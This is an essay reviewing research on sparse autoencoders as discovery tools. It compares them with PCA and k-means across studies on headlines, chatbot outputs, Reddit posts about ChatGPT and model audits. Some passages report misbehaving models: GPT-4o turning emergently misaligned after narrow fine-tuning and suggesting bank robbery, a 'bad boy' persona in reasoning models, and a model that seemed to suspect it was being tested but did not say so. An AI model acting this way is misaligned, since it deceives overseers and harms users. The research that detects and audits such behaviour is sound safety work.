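The searches for refusal, harmful intent and deception all began with a concept someone had already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs have disappointed on such tasks and are better suited to finding concepts nobody specified in advance.

### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

In AxBench and the 113 probing tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, the researchers named the concept beforehand. SAEs have done well in tasks where the researcher has to find the concept. For example, a researcher might ask what makes people click on a news headline, and the answer might be "surprise". An "unknown" concept can be quite ordinary, because "unknown" means only that the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer.

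Peng and colleagues' main example is a method for generating hypotheses that Movva and colleagues published in 2025:

1. Turn each text into an embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text, and train an SAE on the embeddings.
2. Keep the latents that best predict the outcome, such as the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each of these latents, which gives hypotheses of the form "headlines about X get more clicks".

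The hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from prompting a language model, from topic models, from counting short sequences of words, or from using the embeddings without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. Researchers have applied a similar method to data on which chatbot responses people prefer, and found that people often chose toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasized environmental sustainability. This finding has some relevance to safety because developers use such data to train chat models.

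An unreliable latent does less harm when it is used to suggest hypotheses than when it is used as a detector. If a latent is active on only half of the headlines that express surprise, a monitor built on it would miss the other half. A researcher could still learn from it that surprise might matter, label the headlines for surprise directly, and test the hypothesis without the latent. Researchers can rule out false leads with the same test, but they can't use it to find a concept that no latent suggested. For a safety team, missing a concept is probably worse than following a false lead.

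This argument explains why an unsupervised method can be useful even if it loses to a linear probe, but not why that method should be an SAE, since PCA, ICA and k-means are unsupervised too. Peng and colleagues argue for SAEs in particular because SAE latents are precise. They cite an Anthropic study in which a model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". A component for animals in general would not have shown whether the model had planned the rhyme.

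The comparisons that Peng and colleagues describe don't test whether classical components are precise enough for such work, because their baselines include neither PCA nor k-means.

### A question mark in the harmful-intent data

SAEs lost to a linear probe in DeepMind's harmful-intent test, but they had a small success during data preparation. Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated the harmful HarmBench prompts from the harmless Alpaca ones. One of the best responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions while the harmful prompts were all instructions.

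Such a flaw can matter even if it affects only a minority of prompts. If 40 per cent of the harmless prompts contained a question mark and none of the harmful ones did, a detector based only on question marks would reach an AUROC of 0.7 without representing anything about harm. Smith and colleagues doubted they would have noticed the problem from linear probes alone, unless they had read through the prompts.

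However, Smith and colleagues also report that Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws using a linear probe. The method is to run the probe on a large amount of ordinary text and read the highest-scoring passages. If a probe for harmful intent gives its highest scores to blunt but innocent commands, it has probably learned the form of the prompts. Smith and colleagues suspect that this method would have worked for them too.

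An SAE should have some advantage when a data set has several flaws, because each flaw can have its own latent, while a probe's top passages reflect all of them together. But the probe takes almost no computation, and its top passages show which shortcuts the classifier uses, whereas a latent that separates the two groups may play no part in the classifier. For something as simple as punctuation, the probe seems to be good enough.

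Smith and colleagues also point out that a researcher debugging a data set can use any model with a public SAE, even if it isn't the model that will eventually use the data, because the flaw is in the text. For this task, that removes most of the objection that SAEs cost too much.

### Comparing large sets of text

*Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses an existing SAE, which the company Goodfire trained for Llama 3.3 70B, in the same way to compare the outputs of different chatbots. The researchers ran the texts through Llama and recorded each latent's highest value in each text. Then they looked for latents that differed between two sets of texts.

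One experiment compared responses to 1,000 user prompts from Grok 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with those from nine other models. A language model turned the largest differences between latents into short hypotheses, and a language-model judge checked each hypothesis against the responses. Grok 4 was unusually careful to point out ambiguities in a question, GPT-OSS-120B used many tables, and Gemini often began with phrases such as "Of course!". On average, the confirmed properties were 26 to 47 percentage points more common in the model they described than in any of the others.

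The baseline was a language model that read pairs of responses, listed the differences and summarized them. It found less pronounced differences than the SAE method did and used more tokens. To compare one fine-tuned model with its base model, it used 3.3 million tokens, while the SAE method used 700,000. For the three chatbots together, it used 25.3 million, compared with 3.5 million for the SAE method.

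These counts leave out the compute used to train the SAE. The saving comes from computing the latent values once and reusing them for every later question, so it doesn't depend on sparsity and would work equally well with PCA or ICA coefficients. The experiment had no classical baseline, so we don't know whether PCA or ICA components would give hypotheses as clear as "uses a lot of tables".

The researchers also searched for pairs of latents that occur together more often than expected. Their measure was normalized pointwise mutual information:

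NPMI = log[p(a and b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a and b)

The normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of two latents is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are only ever active together. Suppose each latent is active on 15 out of 10,000 texts, and both are active on 10. Their NPMI is 0.88, because if they were independent, both would be active on about 0.02 texts on average.

To test the search, the researchers took a collection of ordinary texts and added some with an odd combination of properties, such as Croatian text full of emojis. Pairs of relevant latents stood out even when only 10 texts in 10,000 had the combination. A language model that read the whole collection did not reliably find the planted combinations. On real internet comments, the search linked offensive language with religion, race and gender, while the language model mentioned only religion.

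To test clustering, the researchers generated 960 news paragraphs that differed in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they were about the past or the future. Clusters based on ordinary text embeddings mostly followed the topic. With the SAE, the researchers could keep only the latents related to another property, such as writing style, and the clusters then followed that property. Plain k-means has no equivalent to this filtering step. But the approach failed on real tweets, where neither the embedding clusters nor the SAE clusters matched the sentiment or emotion labels.

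### The same features from k-means and PCA

The most direct comparison of discoveries comes from *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. The researchers wanted to find effects of ChatGPT on its users without deciding beforehand which effects to look for.

Dai and colleagues trained an SAE with 128 latents, four of them active on each post, and tracked how often each topic appeared. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7 per cent in January 2023 to 3.0 per cent in November 2025. Posts about attachment to or companionship with AI rose from 0.6 per cent to a peak of 3.8 per cent in April 2025. Both began to rise around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They calculate that a monitoring version of their method could have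 detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it.

They then repeated the factorization with k-means, using 128 centres, and with PCA, using 64 components and counting the positive and negative ends of each as separate features. They considered two features a match if their values across the posts were more similar than those of nearly all the matches that appeared after random shuffling. When one feature corresponded to several in the other set, they counted it as split or merged in the table.

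| Compared with the SAE | One-to-one matches | SAE features split or merged | Found only by the SAE | Found only by the other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 83 | 39 | 6 | 10 |
| PCA | 76 | 42 | 10 | 8 |

K-means missed only 6 of the 128 SAE features and found 10 that the SAE missed. All three methods found the features important to the study's conclusions, including the one for therapy. A researcher using only k-means would therefore probably have made the same discovery.

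This is good evidence that an SAE was unnecessary for this study, but we can learn little from it about the inside of a language model. Dai and colleagues factorized text embeddings from an OpenAI embedding model, one vector per post, not the activations of ChatGPT or any other chatbot. An embedding represents what a post is about, while the activations inside a chatbot might also represent what the chatbot is going to do.

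The features were also common. With four of 128 latents active on each post, the average latent is active on about 3 per cent of posts, or 4,300 of them. PCA and k-means should do well here, because every topic has thousands of examples and there are few topics to separate.

The matching rule is also fairly lenient. With so many posts, even a weak relationship can exceed what random shuffling produces, so two matched features may represent related topics rather than the same one. The few unmatched features, meanwhile, may result only from the randomness of training. Comparing two SAEs that differ only in their starting points would show how many features normally go unmatched.

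### A persona behind emergent misalignment

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is a stronger example of discovery inside a model. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect with other training data. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, for instance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

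The puzzle was what connects bad advice about cars with robbing banks. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its original training data. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and calculate how much each latent's average activation increased.
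2. Keep the 1,000 latents with the largest increases.
3. Add each of these latents' directions to the original model's activations, and select the ten that cause the most misalignment while keeping incoherent responses to at most 10 per cent.
4. Read the passages that activate these ten most strongly.

The "toxic persona" latent had the strongest effect. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The latent was active in every misaligned model in the study. In some cases, misalignment caused by a training procedure showed up in the latent's activation before it showed up in the ordinary evaluation of the model's responses.

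Choosing ten latents out of 1,000 by their steering effect makes some of them look better than they are. The tests on the fine-tuned models are more convincing, because the researchers selected the latents by their effect on the original model. Some independent support comes from OpenAI's reasoning models, which sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

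This was a discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense, because the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to explain but not which concept inside the model would explain it. The search still depended on supervision, since they had one version of the model with the behaviour, one without it, and prompts that brought out the difference.

With that much supervision, simpler methods might also work. Subtracting the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's gives a single direction without a dictionary. That direction might well control misalignment, but it would combine everything the training changed, including any effect on style or subject matter. PCA on the individual differences would give several directions, much like the decomposition Pan and colleagues used to study refusal training.

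The SAE's clearest advantage here is in the last step. It learned its latents from ordinary text before the comparison, so the researchers could look up what else activated each one. Researchers can also look up the passages that score highest on a PCA component, but a component fitted to 44 prompts may combine several changes that happened together. Running PCA on the same before-and-after activations, with the same steering test, would show how much the 2.1 million latents contributed.

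### Why rare features are the hard case

The best reason to expect SAEs to discover more than classical methods is that their dictionaries are larger. An idealized calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the most common concept appears on one token in 10, the second on one in 20, the third on one in 30, and so on, and that a dictionary gives one component to each concept, starting with the most common.

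| Components | Rarest concept with its own component | Tokens needed for 1,000 examples of it |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 in 1,280 | 1.3 million |
| 2,304 (PCA or ICA on Gemma 2 2B) | 1 in 23,040 | 23 million |
| 16,384 | 1 in 163,840 | 164 million |
| 2.1 million | 1 in 21 million | 21 billion |

PCA and ICA can't go beyond the second row on that model, however much data they have. In principle, K-means and K-SVD can use as many components as an SAE, but they would need to process the same enormous amount of text.

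In practice, an SAE may use many of its latents for narrow versions of common concepts, such as news about one particular war, and have none for a rarer concept that matters more. In tests on artificial data with known features, most SAEs recovered very few of the rare features.

Testing this on a real model is difficult. Suppose a concept appears on one token in a million. A random sample of 10 million tokens would contain about ten examples, and someone would have to find them among the rest. Searching for text that activates the latent is much easier, but researchers can use the results only to estimate how often the latent gives false alarms, not how many examples it misses. This search can't be used for concepts that have no latent.

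Planting known examples, as in the test with Croatian emojis, avoids this problem. However, the SAE in that test had already learned about Croatian and emojis from other text, so the test showed that it could find a rare combination of familiar concepts, not that an SAE can learn a rare concept from a few examples. This prior learning is still a practical advantage of large public dictionaries, since PCA fitted to the same 10,000 texts would have had only ten examples to learn from.

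A fairer test would mix a known number of unusual passages into the training text, fit every method to the same activations, and check which methods produce a component for those passages. Repeating this with one passage in a thousand, in a hundred thousand and in ten million would show how rare the passages can be before each method misses them. It is reasonable to expect SAEs to do better on rare features, but there will be little direct evidence for this until someone runs such a test.

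### From components to written explanations

Auditing a model before its release is the most practical use for discovery, because auditors don't know what they will find. In 2025, Smith and colleagues listed it among the few areas where SAEs still showed promise. By 2026, Anthropic's auditors had a competing tool that translates an activation directly into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

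A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second reads those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes

average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V writes the text and R rebuilds the activation from it. This is the same squared error that PCA, k-means and SAEs minimize, but a piece of text takes the place of the coefficients. The two models first practise on summaries written by Claude, and reinforcement learning then rewards explanations that allow a more accurate reconstruction. The trained versions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

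Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer text to SAE latents for two reasons. An SAE can describe an activation only as a weighted sum of the latents it has, and the gaps in that set are hard to predict. Someone also has to work out what each latent means.

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to investigate why an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The explanations also revealed cases where the model appeared to suspect that it was being tested but did not say so.

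In a separate test, automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Auditors with the written explanations were better at finding the cause than those with the baseline tools, and they could find it without seeing the training data responsible.

The explanations can also be wrong. They sometimes mention details that are not in the prompt, such as a particular king when the text refers only to his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore pay more attention to themes that recur over several tokens, and check important conclusions by other means. In the rhyming example, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and steered the model with the difference. The steering changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time.

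In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable components and towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey considers translating activations into text tractable and says that such tools underlie monitors Anthropic already uses, although they are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced a similar move at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety.

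Other researchers question whether models need to be decomposed at all. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that individual MLP neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they activate. In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and it conflicts with SAEBench, where SAE latents were easier to describe than neurons. But if he is right, the usual reason for choosing an overcomplete dictionary over PCA is much weaker, and so is the reason for using either.

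These changes affect SAEs more than classical methods, because much of the reason to put so much compute into SAEs was the hope that they would produce a complete list of a model's concepts, which PCA was never expected to do. Written explanations also take a lot of compute, since they require training two more language models, and they can invent details, so they need to be checked against something that can't. A coefficient on a fixed direction can serve as that check, whether the direction comes from PCA, an SAE or a labelled contrast. To check a particular claim, such as whether the model is treating a user as Russian, an auditor needs one good direction for that claim, and already knows from the explanation which concept to label.
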